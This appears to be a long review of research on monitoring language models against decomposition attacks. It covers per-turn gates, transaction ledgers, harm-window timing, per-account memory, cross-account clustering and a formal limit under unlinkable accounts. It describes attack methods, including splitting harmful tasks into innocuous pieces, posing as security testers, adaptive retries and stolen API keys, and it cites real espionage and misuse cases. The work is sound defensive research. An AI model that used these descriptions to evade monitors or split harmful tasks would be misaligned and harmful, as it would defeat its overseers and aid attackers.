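Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, propose a monitor called TurnGate that reads each draft answer before the user does. It looks for the first answer that would complete the harm. If g is the harmful aim and xₜ is the conversation up to turn t, including the draft answer, that turn is

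t\* = the smallest t for which Suff(xₜ, g) = 1.

Suff equals 1 when the conversation contains enough information for a capable person to achieve g. If this never happens, t\* is infinite. If the reader can guess the rest of the crossword after 25 answers, t\* is 25. Blocking the 24th answer withholds a hint that was not yet dangerous, while waiting until the 26th is too late because the reader can already work out the solution.

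To train such a monitor, Shen and colleagues needed conversations in which t\* was known. They let an automated attacker pursue aims in chemistry and cybersecurity by exploring a tree of possible questions. The attacker tried another line of questions when one failed, and stopped when an evaluator judged the collected answers sufficient. They also generated harmless conversations with the same technical vocabulary. The dataset has 8,000 conversations of each kind, built from 400 harmful and 400 harmless starting prompts.

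TurnGate is a small model, Qwen3-4B, that first learned from these labels and then from rewards for its decisions:

- It gains for passing an answer before t\* and for blocking the answer at t\*.
- It loses for passing the answer at t\* and for blocking anything in a harmless conversation.
- It loses less for an early block the closer the block comes to t\*. In one version of the scoring, a block at turn 20 when t\* is 25 earns 20/25, or 0.8, of the full credit.

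The table shows results on conversations based on prompts outside the training data. For harmful conversations, "on time" means the monitor blocked exactly the answer at t\*.

| Monitor (percent) | Harmless passed | Harmful: on time | Harmful: early | Harmful: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, whole conversation | 99.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3Guard, whole conversation | 86.3 | 12.0 | 9.2 | 78.8 |
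| GPT-5.2, whole conversation | 82.6 | 13.9 | 7.3 | 78.7 |
| GPT-5.2, user's questions only | 64.8 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to judge entire conversations | 60.9 | 28.2 | 62.9 | 8.9 |
| TurnGate | 83.4 | 41.4 | 40.9 | 17.7 |

The first two rows support the AgentHazard result, and this test included harmless conversations for comparison. Llama Guard 3 missed nearly every harmful case, even though it saw the history, the question and the draft answer. Giving it a summary of the conversation written by another model lowered its miss rate only to 99.0 percent.

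TurnGate and GPT-5.2, which was given the whole conversation, each blocked about 17 percent of harmless conversations. TurnGate blocked 82 percent of the harmful ones and GPT-5.2 blocked 21 percent, although GPT-5.2 is far more capable in general. Training a monitor to recognize when harm becomes complete therefore helps a great deal.

The evidence that the monitor needs the answers is weaker. GPT-5.2 caught more attacks when it read only the questions, though it also stopped twice as many harmless conversations. A direct test would include a monitor trained on the same labels without the answers, but the comparison has none.

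The "questions only" row also tests Chen and colleagues' approach a second time. It caught 59 percent of attacks and stopped 35 percent of harmless conversations, far worse than on DecomposedHarm. The shared technical vocabulary probably explains much of the difference. An operator with many chemists or programmers among its users should expect results closer to those of this harder test.

When Shen and colleagues trained and tested TurnGate on chemistry alone, it passed 97 percent of harmless conversations and missed 12 percent of harmful ones. For cybersecurity alone, the figures were 93 and 21 percent. Both specialists did better on average than the joint version in the table, though the test used only about 30 harmful starting prompts per field. The chemistry specialist missed half of the cybersecurity attacks. A company could therefore keep a detector for each category and still give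 every detector the whole conversation, as long as something sends each conversation to the right detector.

An attacker who reacts to blocks is harder to stop. Shen and colleagues let their automated attacker change its questions after each block and try again. Against TurnGate, the attacker's success rate was 26 percent after one round of five attempts and nearly 68 percent after five rounds. Against the best of the other defenses, it reached about 77 percent. On harmful requests from other benchmarks, TurnGate lowered the success rate in 10 of 12 categories, all except economic harm and malware in one benchmark.

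Like any monitor that judges content, TurnGate has difficulty with matched benign requests. Whether a set of answers is enough for a harmful purpose depends on the answers, so TurnGate would probably block both an attacker and an honest professional who needs all of them. The design also treats a block as the end of the episode, but a real user can start a new conversation or use another account.

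### Keeping the record apart from the judgment

A monitor that rereads the whole transcript has more to read as the work goes on. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects the monitor's judgment. The paper studies an agent that misbehaves on its own rather than a user who splits a request, but in both cases the monitor must find evidence scattered through a long transcript.

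In their simulated task, an agent looks through a user's email to see how much she owes her friends and then pays them. The researchers planted one of four violations:

- The agent pays an address that differs from the right one by a letter.
- It pays the wrong person for a role named in the user's files.
- It splits a forbidden transfer into several smaller ones.
- It spends from a budget category that the user has ruled out.

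They then lengthened the transcripts with harmless email and file searches, up to more than 50,000 tokens. Each transcript has a harmless twin without the violation, and the monitor rates both from 1 to 5 for suspicion. The measure is the suspicion gap,

Δ = average score of the harmful transcripts − average score of the harmless ones.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, the gap shrank to almost zero in the longest transcripts because the monitor gave high scores to harmless transcripts too, sometimes higher than to harmful ones. This is the "paranoia" of the title. An operator who looked only at recall might not notice the problem, because a monitor that flags every transcript also has high recall.

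Yang and colleagues' remedy uses two calls to a language model. The first reads the whole transcript and writes a neutral ledger of relevant facts, such as who received how much and which limits the user set. The second reads only the ledger and decides how suspicious the facts are. In the newspaper's case, the ledger might contain "reader has 24 of 30 answers to the current prize puzzle", which is far shorter than the conversation. With the ledger, the gap for Sonnet 4.5 stayed above 1.5 points for most of the violations, even in the longest transcripts.

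The weakest result was for the split transfer, the only one of the four that is compositional. Without a ledger, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to rate 80 to 100 percent of these transcripts, apparently because it mistook the question for a request to help launder money. The ledger's neutral wording prevented the refusals, but the second model sometimes saw nothing suspicious in a neutral list of ordinary payments and gave low scores. A record-keeper has to choose which facts to record before anyone has judged them, and it can leave out the ones that reveal the pattern.

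Yang and colleagues also wrote separate record-keeping instructions for each kind of violation, so the first stage already had a description of what to look for. In live use, someone would have to write these instructions in advance, and a violation that fits none of them might never enter the ledger, much as RouteGuard's router can fail to send a harmful conversation to any expert. The method does help with anticipated patterns, and all seven Claude models in the test improved on the ruled-out budget category. The weakest, Claude Haiku 3.5, improved little on the harder violations.

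### When the flag comes

DecomposedHarm's scoring credits a flag on any request up to the one that makes the harm achievable. A monitor could therefore get full marks for objecting to the opening message of an attack, before the conversation contains any evidence. Pramod and colleagues propose a stricter test based on three points in an agent's transcript:

- E is the first message in which the agent commits to doing anything harmful.
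- O is the first message in which it commits to the attacker's overall aim.
- Oexec is the first tool call at or after O, which carries the aim out.

The interval from E to Oexec is the harm window. A monitor earns credit only if its first flag falls inside it.

Suppose the newspaper's agent gives ordinary hints for 20 messages. In message 21 it announces that it will open the locked solutions file. In message 40 it announces that it will enter the finished grid in the contest for the reader, and in message 41 it submits the entry. The harm window runs from message 21 to message 41.

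A flag at message 45 comes too late to stop the reader from submitting the entry. It may still help the newspaper investigate or disqualify the reader, but many harms can't be remedied even that much, such as data theft, where nobody can recall the data once it has left the system.

A flag at message 5 creates a different problem. The reader has asked only for hints by then, and a monitor that stops such sessions also stops honest solvers who begin the same way. A limit on the false-positive rate protects those solvers only if the harmless conversations in the test resemble the openings of attacks. Flags before E may mean the monitor is reacting to something other than the harm.

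The table gives results with Gemma 4 as the monitor, at a false-positive rate of at most 10 percent. The last column shows the AUC on prompt injections, which in this test arrive in a tool's output.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC, split tasks | Caught at any time (percent) | Caught in the window (percent) | AUC, injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's latest message; the action in it | 0.904 | 78 | 33 | 0.921 |
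| Whole conversation; the tasks taken together | 0.960 | 96 | 17 | 0.521 |
| Whole conversation; the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94 | 43 | 0.985 |
| Quotations picked from the conversation; how suspicious they are | 0.953 | 93 | 50 | 0.990 |
| User messages and tool outputs; chance of a harmful goal (Chen and colleagues' plain prompt) | 0.945 | 94 | 14 | 0.511 |

Four of these monitors have an AUC of about 0.95 on split tasks, but none raises its first flag in the window more than half the time. Other models did only slightly better, and the best reached about 56 percent. These rates are also inflated, because the researchers chose each threshold on the same conversations they used for scoring. With thresholds fixed beforehand, Gemma's rates were about 12 points lower on average.

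The monitor that picks out quotations before judging them works somewhat like Yang and colleagues' ledger, and it had the best timing of the Gemma monitors. Separating the two steps may therefore help even when transcripts are short. It did not improve overall detection, and with Qwen3.6 as the monitor, it did worse than others that judged the agent's actions.

Almost all the badly timed flags were early, but some were worse than others. The monitor that judges the tasks together often flagged the user's request just before the agent agreed to it. Most operators would want that flag, and if it is counted as correct, this monitor scores as well as the one that judges the agent's latest action. Allowing four extra messages before E raised the scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 points. Other early flags fell on preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and one of 21 that the researchers examined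 had nothing harmful before it.

The labels are uncertain too. Claude Opus 5 labeled where E falls in each split task. A second model also labeled 40 transcripts, and the two chose exactly the same message in 67.5 percent of them. The typical window is ten messages long, so small disagreements can't explain flags that come far too early.

A further experiment suggests that monitors react partly to how a conversation sounds. Pramod and colleagues copied the harmful transcripts up to a harmful step, then had the agent refuse that step. In copies where the agent refused the first harmful step, it had done nothing wrong, but with most models even the monitors that judge actions flagged 28 to 48 percent of these copies. The monitor that judges the tasks together usually gave the refusal itself a suspicion score of 8 to 9.3 out of 10.

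The injection column covers transcripts that all contain a malicious instruction, including the harmless ones, in which the agent ignores it. A monitor that judges the content of the conversation does hardly better than guessing because the instruction appears in both kinds of transcript, but a monitor that judges the agent's actions can tell them apart. On split tasks, switching from judging content to judging actions lowered AUC by less than 0.01 and more than doubled the share of flags in the window.

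When Pramod and colleagues lowered the limit on false positives from 10 to 2 percent, five of six combinations of monitor and attack type had no workable threshold with Gemma, because too many harmless conversations received the maximum score. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the cumulative monitors flagged about 14 percent of harmless conversations at a threshold of 9 on the ten-point scale. At a threshold of 10, they flagged none and still caught 55 percent of the attacks. Where attackers are rare, that second setting could be more useful than one that catches 95 percent of attacks, but the test included only about 130 harmless conversations, too few to show that the false-positive rate is below even 1 percent.

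## Harms spread over many conversations and accounts

A monitor that rereads a whole conversation has no access to the user's earlier ones. The crossword reader can ask each of the thirty questions in its own conversation, or split them among five friends with separate accounts. The table shows how many of the thirty questions a monitor could check together, depending on what it stores.

| The monitor remembers | One conversation | Thirty conversations, one account | Thirty conversations, five accounts |
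|---|---|---|---|
| Only the current request | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The conversation | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| The account | 30 | 30 | 6 |
| All of the service's traffic | 30 | 30 | 30 |

A monitor that stores all the traffic has the thirty questions, but they are mixed in with everyone else's, so it first has to work out which ones belong together.

### What real attackers do

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organizations and broke into a handful of them. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group's software split each intrusion into small technical tasks for separate Claude agents. Each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The software tracked progress and collected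 results across sessions, so the agents could do their tasks without being given the operation's overall purpose. Besides splitting the work, the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defenses.

Anthropic attributes the detection to "the sustained nature of the attack". At its peak, the operation made several requests per second, far faster than people could type them. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them. A smaller or slower campaign might not have stood out as much.

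Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. By then, the 2025 campaign's methods had spread to every class of attacker that Anthropic investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In one espionage group, a lead agent divided the work among many others running in parallel. This is weak evidence of an attempt to hide, because honest programmers also divide work among agents to finish sooner.

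Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected attackers' prompt logs from computers running coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the attackers had accidentally exposed these logs online and had mostly used closed models, which companies run behind safeguards.

Talos lists splitting risky work across sessions and files as one of several effective ways around those safeguards. Usually, though, attackers simply claimed to have permission and the model complied. In one case, a model began to object to a tool for flooding websites with traffic only after it had built the basic version. TurnGate was designed with this kind of late reaction in mind.

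These reports show that real attackers split tasks and sometimes succeed, but they are a poor guide to how often attackers do this. Anthropic chose its 2026 cases because they were notable or new and warns that they aren't typical. Talos could study only people careless enough to leave their logs exposed. More careful attackers, who probably have more reason to split their work, would be missing from such a collection.

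Some misuse is also split into harmless-looking parts without anyone planning it that way. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) cites an OpenAI report about people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models at each step, for instance to write cover letters and answer interview questions. Honest applicants send the same requests, and the fraud is in the false identity, which the model has no way to check.

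### How much splitting helps an attacker

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in 2024 that people can misuse a combination of models even when each model is safe by itself. Brown and colleagues measured the benefit to the attacker, which they call misuse uplift:

Δ = r(attack) − r(weak).

Here r(attack) is the share of harmful tasks that the attacker completes with help from a strong model with safeguards, and r(weak) is the share that the attacker could complete with a weaker model without safeguards.

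Measuring uplift requires questions that the weak model can't answer and that the strong model could answer but refuses to. Most existing tests fail one of these conditions. The researchers built a pipeline, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, that rewrites existing multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge to make them harder and more clearly harmful. It keeps a question only if several strong models agree on the answer, Claude refuses it, and two weak models usually get it wrong. About 1 percent of the candidates passed, leaving 50 biology questions. The pipeline relies on agreement between models instead of expert checking, so some of the "correct" answers may be wrong.

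In the main experiment, a small open model split each question, the target model answered the parts, and the small model combined the answers. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. Each attack could call the target model at most twelve times per question.

| Target model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
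| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 81.2 |

Splitting clearly worked better than jailbreaks against GPT-5 and o3. The results were about equal against the two Claude models, and a jailbreak worked better against Gemini. All these models are now old, so the table is weak evidence of how current ones would do.

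The jump from 1.3 to 50.6 percent for GPT-5 overstates what the attacker gained. The 1.3 percent score reflects refusals, and guessing alone would score about 25 percent. When the small model did every stage itself, it scored between 28 and 33 percent, so GPT-5's answers added around 20 points.

Splitting also lowered accuracy, compared with asking directly, on questions that the target model was willing to answer. An attacker therefore benefits only where splitting avoids a refusal, and only if the target is more capable than the models the attacker can run without safeguards. The larger open model, Qwen3-235B, answered 73 percent of the biology questions both alone and with GPT-5's help, while Qwen2.5-72B answered 68 percent alone and 78 percent with help. As freely available models improve, attackers gain less from splitting a task for a guarded model.

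### Remembering each user

Brown and colleagues then tested how well detectors could spot the parts. For the harmless class, they used questions that models answer willingly, split in the same way. Llama Guard 3, given one prompt at a time, had an AUC of 0.60 on split questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89. The parts therefore contain some evidence of the attack, but even after this training the detector recognized them less reliably than jailbreaks.

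Their remedy is a monitor that scores every prompt and saves up to 30 of the most suspicious from each account, whatever their age. Saving only the latest requests would lose old evidence as new requests arrived. With each new request, a language model uses the saved prompts together to classify the user as harmful or not. If the user is classified as harmful, the service denies their further requests.

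In tests on simulated histories of 10 to 400 requests, memory raised the AUC of the retrained Llama Guard only from 0.76 to 0.79, but raised that of the general model Llama 3 70B from 0.71 to 0.86. Presumably the larger model is better at finding connections between prompts. When harmful requests made up a small part of a user's history, false positives still rose considerably for every classifier.

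This defense assumes that each person uses only one account. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could change accounts, but point out that each new account takes time and money to set up and that switching can look unusual. AI companies could also check identities as banks do, which would make switching harder still.

The API key thefts that Anthropic describes weaken this argument. These keys let a customer's software use a paid account, and attackers used stolen ones to run their own work. One political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, with his or her requests hidden among those of the real owners. A monitor that tracks activity by account would treat the attacker and the victim as one user. Blocking that user would cut off a paying customer.

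### Grouping conversations across accounts

Several of the same researchers later built a monitor that looks for related conversations regardless of who sent them. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) use the 2025 espionage campaign as their model case. They write that Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions. That description fits Anthropic's ten-day investigation better than the initial detection, which Anthropic attributes to the attack's persistence.

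The monitor handles each new request as follows.

1. **Score.** An ordinary monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. **Embed.** Another model converts the text into a vector e, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. **Assign.** The system compares e with the center cⱼ of each existing cluster of conversations and finds the largest dot product, e · cⱼ. If even that is below a threshold, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the closest cluster, and the center shifts to take account of it.
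4. **Accumulate.** Each cluster keeps a list of its most suspicious entries, without duplicates. The system adds up the k highest scores. A cluster qualifies for review if the sum passes a threshold and at least k earlier entries exceed a minimum score.
5. **Escalate.** A language model reads the new request alongside the cluster's most suspicious entries, whichever accounts they came from, and allows or denies the request. This happens if the cluster qualifies, or if the request alone is suspicious but not enough to refuse outright.

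Suppose the five friends' questions each score 0.4, and the newspaper blocks single requests at 0.7. With k set to 5 and a threshold of 1.8, the five highest scores in their cluster add up to 2.0 and trigger a review. The reviewing model can then detect that the questions cover different entries in the same prize grid. It is instructed to treat the same offensive step in several sessions as stronger evidence than repetition in one session, and not to deny a request merely for mentioning a security flaw.

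Clustering makes the search practical. If a million earlier conversations form 10,000 clusters, the system compares a new request with 10,000 clusters instead of a million conversations. The last step takes the most computation but rarely runs, and about 99 percent of requests take hardly any longer than with an ordinary monitor.

To test the design, Brown and colleagues built an attack in which a coordinating model holds the full plan and gives narrow pieces of it to GPT-5.2 agents in separate conversations. The tasks were hacking exercises from security contests. One coordinator solved none of the exercises alone, but solved 37 percent when it delegated disguised pieces to the agents. A stronger coordinator, GLM-5, solved 90 percent with or without delegating, which agrees with the earlier finding that capable attackers gain little from splitting up a task.

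The researchers hid these attacks in recorded traffic from coding agents and web chats. Both monitors in the table use GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, and a campaign counts as caught if the monitor denies at least one of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught (percent) | Harmless conversations refused (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0 | 2.72 |
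| 10 | Clustering | 81.1 to 87.2 | 2.35 to 3.09 |
| 100 | Standard | 55 | 1.47 |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8 | 1.47 |

The standard monitor does fairly well here, considering that it never reads more than one conversation. In another test in the same paper, it caught only about 20 percent of distributed attacks, so its recall depends heavily on the setup. The clustering monitor can also produce fewer false positives. To catch 85 percent of campaigns at a hundred to one, it wrongly refused 4.3 percent of harmless conversations, compared with 9.0 percent for the standard monitor. The clustering monitor also flagged campaigns about 30 percent earlier, although in the slowest cases it did so only after about 25 harmful steps.

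Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The table doesn't show this clearly, since the gap is 6 to 12 points at ten to one and about 11 points at a hundred to one. Recall falls for both monitors, but partly because the lower rows use a stricter false-positive rate.

However, the gap is likely to shrink at a real service, which probably has far more than a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one. Suppose a cluster contains five pieces of an attack, each with a score of 0.4, and that 2 percent of harmless requests on the same subject score at least as high. If the cluster also has 50 harmless requests, about one of them scores as high as the attack pieces. If it has 500, about ten do, and the reviewing model may focus on messages from unrelated people. Large harmless clusters also start to pass the threshold by chance, so the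 operator has to raise it. The crossword shows the problem clearly. On the day the prize puzzle appears, thousands of honest solvers ask about the same grid, and between them they cover all thirty clues, just as the five friends do. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* gives a formal proof of this difficulty.

The recall figures come from an attack designed to get past standard monitors. For a harder test, six red-teamers who knew exactly how the clustering monitor worked spent two months attacking successive versions of it. In more than 100,000 attempts, they found one weakness that delayed reviews and another that caused false positives. The researchers changed the design in response. The monitor caught 82 percent of sessions in which red-teamers tried to deceive the reviewing model, and all 29 in which they split a task within one conversation. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks,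 which it wasn't built for, because people who search for a jailbreak tend to reuse variants of it across sessions and accounts. Brown and colleagues concede that an attacker who works hard to avoid detection can still complete part of a task.

### TwinGate, a monitor without account data

Clustering by ordinary meaning works only if the parts of an attack resemble one another. They may share only a purpose, just as crossword questions about wading birds, Greek rivers and jazz singers share only the puzzle. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to place requests with a shared purpose close together, even when their topics differ. It also assumes the worst case about identity, in which all users' requests arrive in a single anonymous stream.

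TwinGate uses two encoders, which are small models that turn text into vectors. One is an existing encoder that the researchers leave unchanged, and it captures what a request literally means. The other learns to group requests by the harmful aim they serve. For a piece i of a harmful aim, with vector zᵢ, the training minimizes

Lᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) Σₚ log [ exp(zᵢ · zₚ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ · zⱼ / τ) ].

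The first sum runs over P(i), the set of other pieces of the same aim. The sum in the denominator runs over every other request in the training batch, including harmless ones. The constant τ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The loss is small when a piece is close to the other pieces of its aim and far from the rest of the batch.

Harmless requests appear only in the denominator, so training pushes them away from harmful clusters but never pulls them toward one another, and they stay as spread out as they naturally are. When Sun and colleagues clustered harmless requests too, performance collapsed. The researchers also include the complete harmful aim in the training data as an anchor. The questions about birds and rivers are far apart, but each is somewhat related to "solve the whole prize crossword", so training can pull both toward it. The complete aim never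 appears in the test traffic.

In operation, TwinGate decides in two stages.

1. The unchanged encoder looks for an earlier request with nearly the same meaning. If there is one, TwinGate repeats the decision it made then.
2. Otherwise, the trained encoder finds the earlier request that is closest in apparent aim. If the similarity passes a threshold, TwinGate blocks the new request. If not, it lets the request through.

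TwinGate then stores both vectors and the decision for future comparisons. The first piece of an attack always passes because there is nothing to compare it with. In one test, the first block came on average at position 2.65, so the attacker had already received between one and two answers on average. Waiting for two matching requests instead of one lowered recall from 77 to 73 percent, and waiting for three lowered it to 51 percent. An attacker who needs only two answers would leave TwinGate very little time to act.

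Sun and colleagues tested the system on a stream drawn from 3.62 million requests. It blocked at least one piece of more than 76 percent of attacks and wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2 percent of harmless requests. A version of Chen and colleagues' conversation monitor wrongly blocked more than 10 percent of harmless requests, but that monitor is designed to follow one user, and here it was given a mixture of requests from unrelated users.

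The 0.2 percent is per request, so it isn't directly comparable with the clustering monitor's rates, which are per conversation. If false positives are independent, a conversation with 20 requests has a 4 percent chance of at least one false positive, which is close to the upper end of the clustering monitor's range. The 0.2 percent is probably also optimistic. Most of the harmless requests came from general collections of instructions, and the researchers removed any that Llama Guard flagged. That leaves out many of the honest questions from chemists and security engineers that look most like pieces of an attack. If an honest user's question nearly duplicates a blocked piece, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision and blocks that question too.

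An automated attacker that adapted to TwinGate reached its goal 9 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent without the defense. Full access to the trained encoder raised its success rate to 18 percent. Both rates are lower than the 24 percent of attacks that TwinGate missed in the main test, because an attacker's failed attempts stay in the store and make later attempts easier to match.

Sun and colleagues also derive a limit on how many pieces can get through. To avoid a match, each piece's vector must point at least an angle r away from the vectors of all the earlier pieces. But a piece that strays more than some angle R from the harmful aim no longer helps to achieve it. Only so many vectors fit into that space, and the number is at most

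n = (2R/r)ᵈ,

where d is the number of dimensions in which useful pieces can vary. If 2R is 1.5 times r, the limit is two pieces when d is 2, but 57 when d is 10. The formula therefore offers real protection only if d is small.

### The privacy cost of reading across users

A monitor that stores a user's 30 most suspicious prompts probably also stores some of their most private ones, such as a question about an illegal drug or a security hole at work. The clustering monitor intrudes more on privacy, since one person's request can cause a language model to read excerpts from strangers' conversations. If 1 percent of requests led to such a review, a service with a million requests a day would run 10,000 reviews daily. A user could also be refused an answer because of what other people had asked, and the company would find it hard to explain the refusal without revealing those people's messages.

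Few safeguards have been published. Brown and colleagues do not discuss privacy in their paper on the clustering monitor. Anthropic designed Clio, a 2024 system that groups conversations to find patterns of use and abuse, to preserve privacy. But Brown and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that Clio's developers published no measurements of how well it detects abuse. Repeatedly regrouping all past conversations, as Clio does, would also be too slow for a monitor that has to decide before the model answers.

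TwinGate uses no account data and stores vectors instead of the requests themselves. This reduces what a leak would expose, but the monitor relies on the vectors preserving the requests' meaning, so a company shouldn't assume they are anonymous. Sun and colleagues accept that keeping every user's requests indefinitely would violate privacy principles. They therefore tested a store of limited size, which merges similar entries when it is full and favors those that recent requests have matched. Even with the pieces of each attack spread as far apart as possible, detection held up well when the store had room for 25 percent of the requests. It declined noticeably at 15 percent and severely at 10 percent.

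Those percentages refer to the test stream, which was tiny compared with a large service's traffic. One graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory held about 6 million requests, and TwinGate could process more than 1,700 per second. At that speed, the memory would fill in about an hour, and storing a quarter of a month's traffic would require about 1.1 billion entries. Deleting entries sooner would better protect users' privacy, but it would also shorten the time a patient attacker has to wait between questions.

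Stricter identity checks would let a company rely more on each account's history and less on monitoring across accounts. But every honest user would have to hand over identity documents, and an attacker with a stolen API key could still use someone else's verified account.

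## When the service cannot know who combines the answers

A monitor can detect that requests from different accounts fit together, but it can't check whether the people behind them share their answers. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, from August 2026, works out how many honest users a service has to refuse in order to stop a decomposition attack if the attacker can use accounts that the service can't connect. Two of its researchers, Bowen Sun and Chaowei Xiao, had also worked on TwinGate.

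### Accounts and hidden groups

The paper assumes that the service refuses the harmful task outright and that the attacker's own model is too weak to complete it. The task divides into pieces of work, called operations, that the service would do for anyone, and the attacker needs all of them. The prize crossword has thirty operations, one per clue, assuming nobody can guess a missing entry from the others.

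The model distinguishes linkable groups from access coalitions. A linkable group is a set of requests that the service can connect through the account, the timing or other records. An access coalition is whoever ends up with the answers in one place. If five friends pool answers from separate accounts that the service can't link, they form five linkable groups but one coalition. A family that shares an account and never compares answers is one group but several coalitions. The service can observe the groups, but it cannot see who pools answers.

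Honest users send matched benign requests, such as a crossword solver's request for help with 4 down, and nobody combines those answers with the other twenty-nine. Honest users also send ordinary background traffic, such as questions about soup.

The researchers then make the defender as strong as they can. It has the full history of requests, exact group labels, unlimited computing power and, optionally, perfect knowledge of which operation each request provides. It lacks only the list of who pools answers with whom. A real monitor that works from the same requests can't do better, so any limit on this ideal defender also applies to the clustering monitor and TwinGate when they work from requests alone.

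### Two worlds with the same traffic

Suppose five accounts each ask the newspaper about six different clues, thirty in all. The accounts could belong to five friends who pool the answers or to five strangers, and the wording, accounts and timing would be identical in either case.

Any rule based only on the traffic gets the same input in both worlds, so it makes the same decisions, or the same decisions with the same probabilities if it uses chance. If the service answers all thirty questions, the friends have the finished grid in the first world, and the strangers have six hints each in the second. If it refuses one, it stops the friends in the first world and turns away an honest solver in the second.

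A better model doesn't help, because anything the service computes from the traffic is also the same in both worlds. The paper proves this for suspicion scores, summaries, embeddings, the model's internal activations, draft answers and further training on the traffic. A detector that reads draft answers can still make an answer less useful, but the draft doesn't show who will receive the other answers.

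The argument doesn't establish how likely each world is. If the five accounts opened within a minute of one another and never repeated a clue, their users would more likely be friends than strangers, and the defender in the model can use such patterns. The limit is most severe when there are no such patterns. The paper calls this condition role exchangeability, meaning that, given everything the service can observe, the attacker's request is equally likely to be any of the requests for the same operation. The proof can't settle how closely real attackers meet this condition, which is an empirical question.

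### The price of stopping an attack

Under role exchangeability, a service must refuse each matched benign request for an operation with the same probability as it refuses the attacker's. If 40 honest solvers ask about 4 down, the newspaper must refuse all 40 to be certain of withholding that hint from the cheat. But the cheat needs every hint, so the newspaper can withhold the one that the fewest honest solvers ask for. If that is the hint for 17 across, which only 12 of them ask for, the newspaper can stop the cheat by refusing those 12 as well.

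The general formula covers many tasks at once and allows one attempt at each operation. For each task, count the matched benign requests for its least requested operation, and let D be the sum of those counts over all the tasks. Let B be the number of matched benign requests that the service is willing to refuse, on average, during one attack campaign. Then no defender can do better on its worst-protected task than

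lowest attack success rate = max(0, 1 − B/D).

If the crossword is the only task to protect, D is 12. A newspaper willing to refuse six honest solvers on average can reduce the cheat's chances to 50 percent by tossing a coin and, on heads, refusing everyone the hint for 17 across. A service with many tasks should use the same coin toss for all of them. With separate tosses, an attacker who needs to complete only one task, no matter which, would almost always find one unprotected.

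The researchers applied the formula to 91 tasks with 365 operations. If each operation has one matched benign request, every task's count is 1 and D is 91, so stopping every task means refusing 91 of the 365 requests, or 24.9 percent. The researchers then collected 11,393 matched benign requests, between 10 and 53 for each operation. With these, D is 1,998, so stopping every task means refusing 1,998 of the 11,393 requests, or 17.5 percent.

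| Matched benign requests | D | Share refused to stop every task (percent) | Lowest attack success if the service refuses 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per operation (365) | 91 | 24.9 | 96.0 |
| Collected set (11,393) | 1,998 | 17.5 | 94.3 |
| Collected set, honest users recur in recognizable groups | Formula does not apply | 0.8 | 0 |

More traffic doesn't change these shares. If twice as many honest people ask for each operation, D doubles, but so does the number of refusals that make up 1 percent. A service that only wants to stop some tasks can start with those that require refusing the fewest benign requests. Stopping a quarter of the 91 tasks means refusing 2.2 percent of the matched benign requests.

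In live use, the service refuses a larger share of benign requests because it has to decide before it knows which operation will be requested least. On a smaller set of 2,167 matched benign requests, a defender with perfect knowledge of operations refused 22.4 percent as they arrived. With hindsight, it would have refused only 17.1 percent. But the formula assumes that no two tasks share an operation. If 80 percent of the operations were shared, one refusal could disrupt several tasks, and the 17.5 percent figure would fall to 13.4 percent.

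### When honest users are recognizable

The defense in the last row of the table refuses far fewer honest users because it drops the assumption of role exchangeability. It assumes that honest users who ask for an operation belong to stable groups the service has dealt with before, while the attacker uses new accounts. The service picks one operation per task and refuses the first request for it from any unfamiliar group. This doesn't affect regular customers, but it stops the attacker from finishing the task. The 0.8 percent who are wrongly refused are honest newcomers.

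Most services are probably somewhere between these extremes. The researchers drew 800 random groupings of the honest requests and let the defender refuse 1 percent of those requests. The median attack success rate was 80 percent, and in nine out of ten groupings it was between 36 and 91 percent. So the same monitor could look good or nearly useless depending on how a service's customers behave.

This advantage disappears if attackers can retry freely. Even when honest users are recognizable, attack success at a 1 percent refusal rate rises from zero to 37 percent with two attempts at each operation, and to 92 percent with sixteen. To withhold an operation, the service has to refuse every attempt. Honest users who are refused also retry, so each of them uses up more of the 1 percent.

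I would put less weight on those two figures than on the reason behind them, since they depend on the way of counting.

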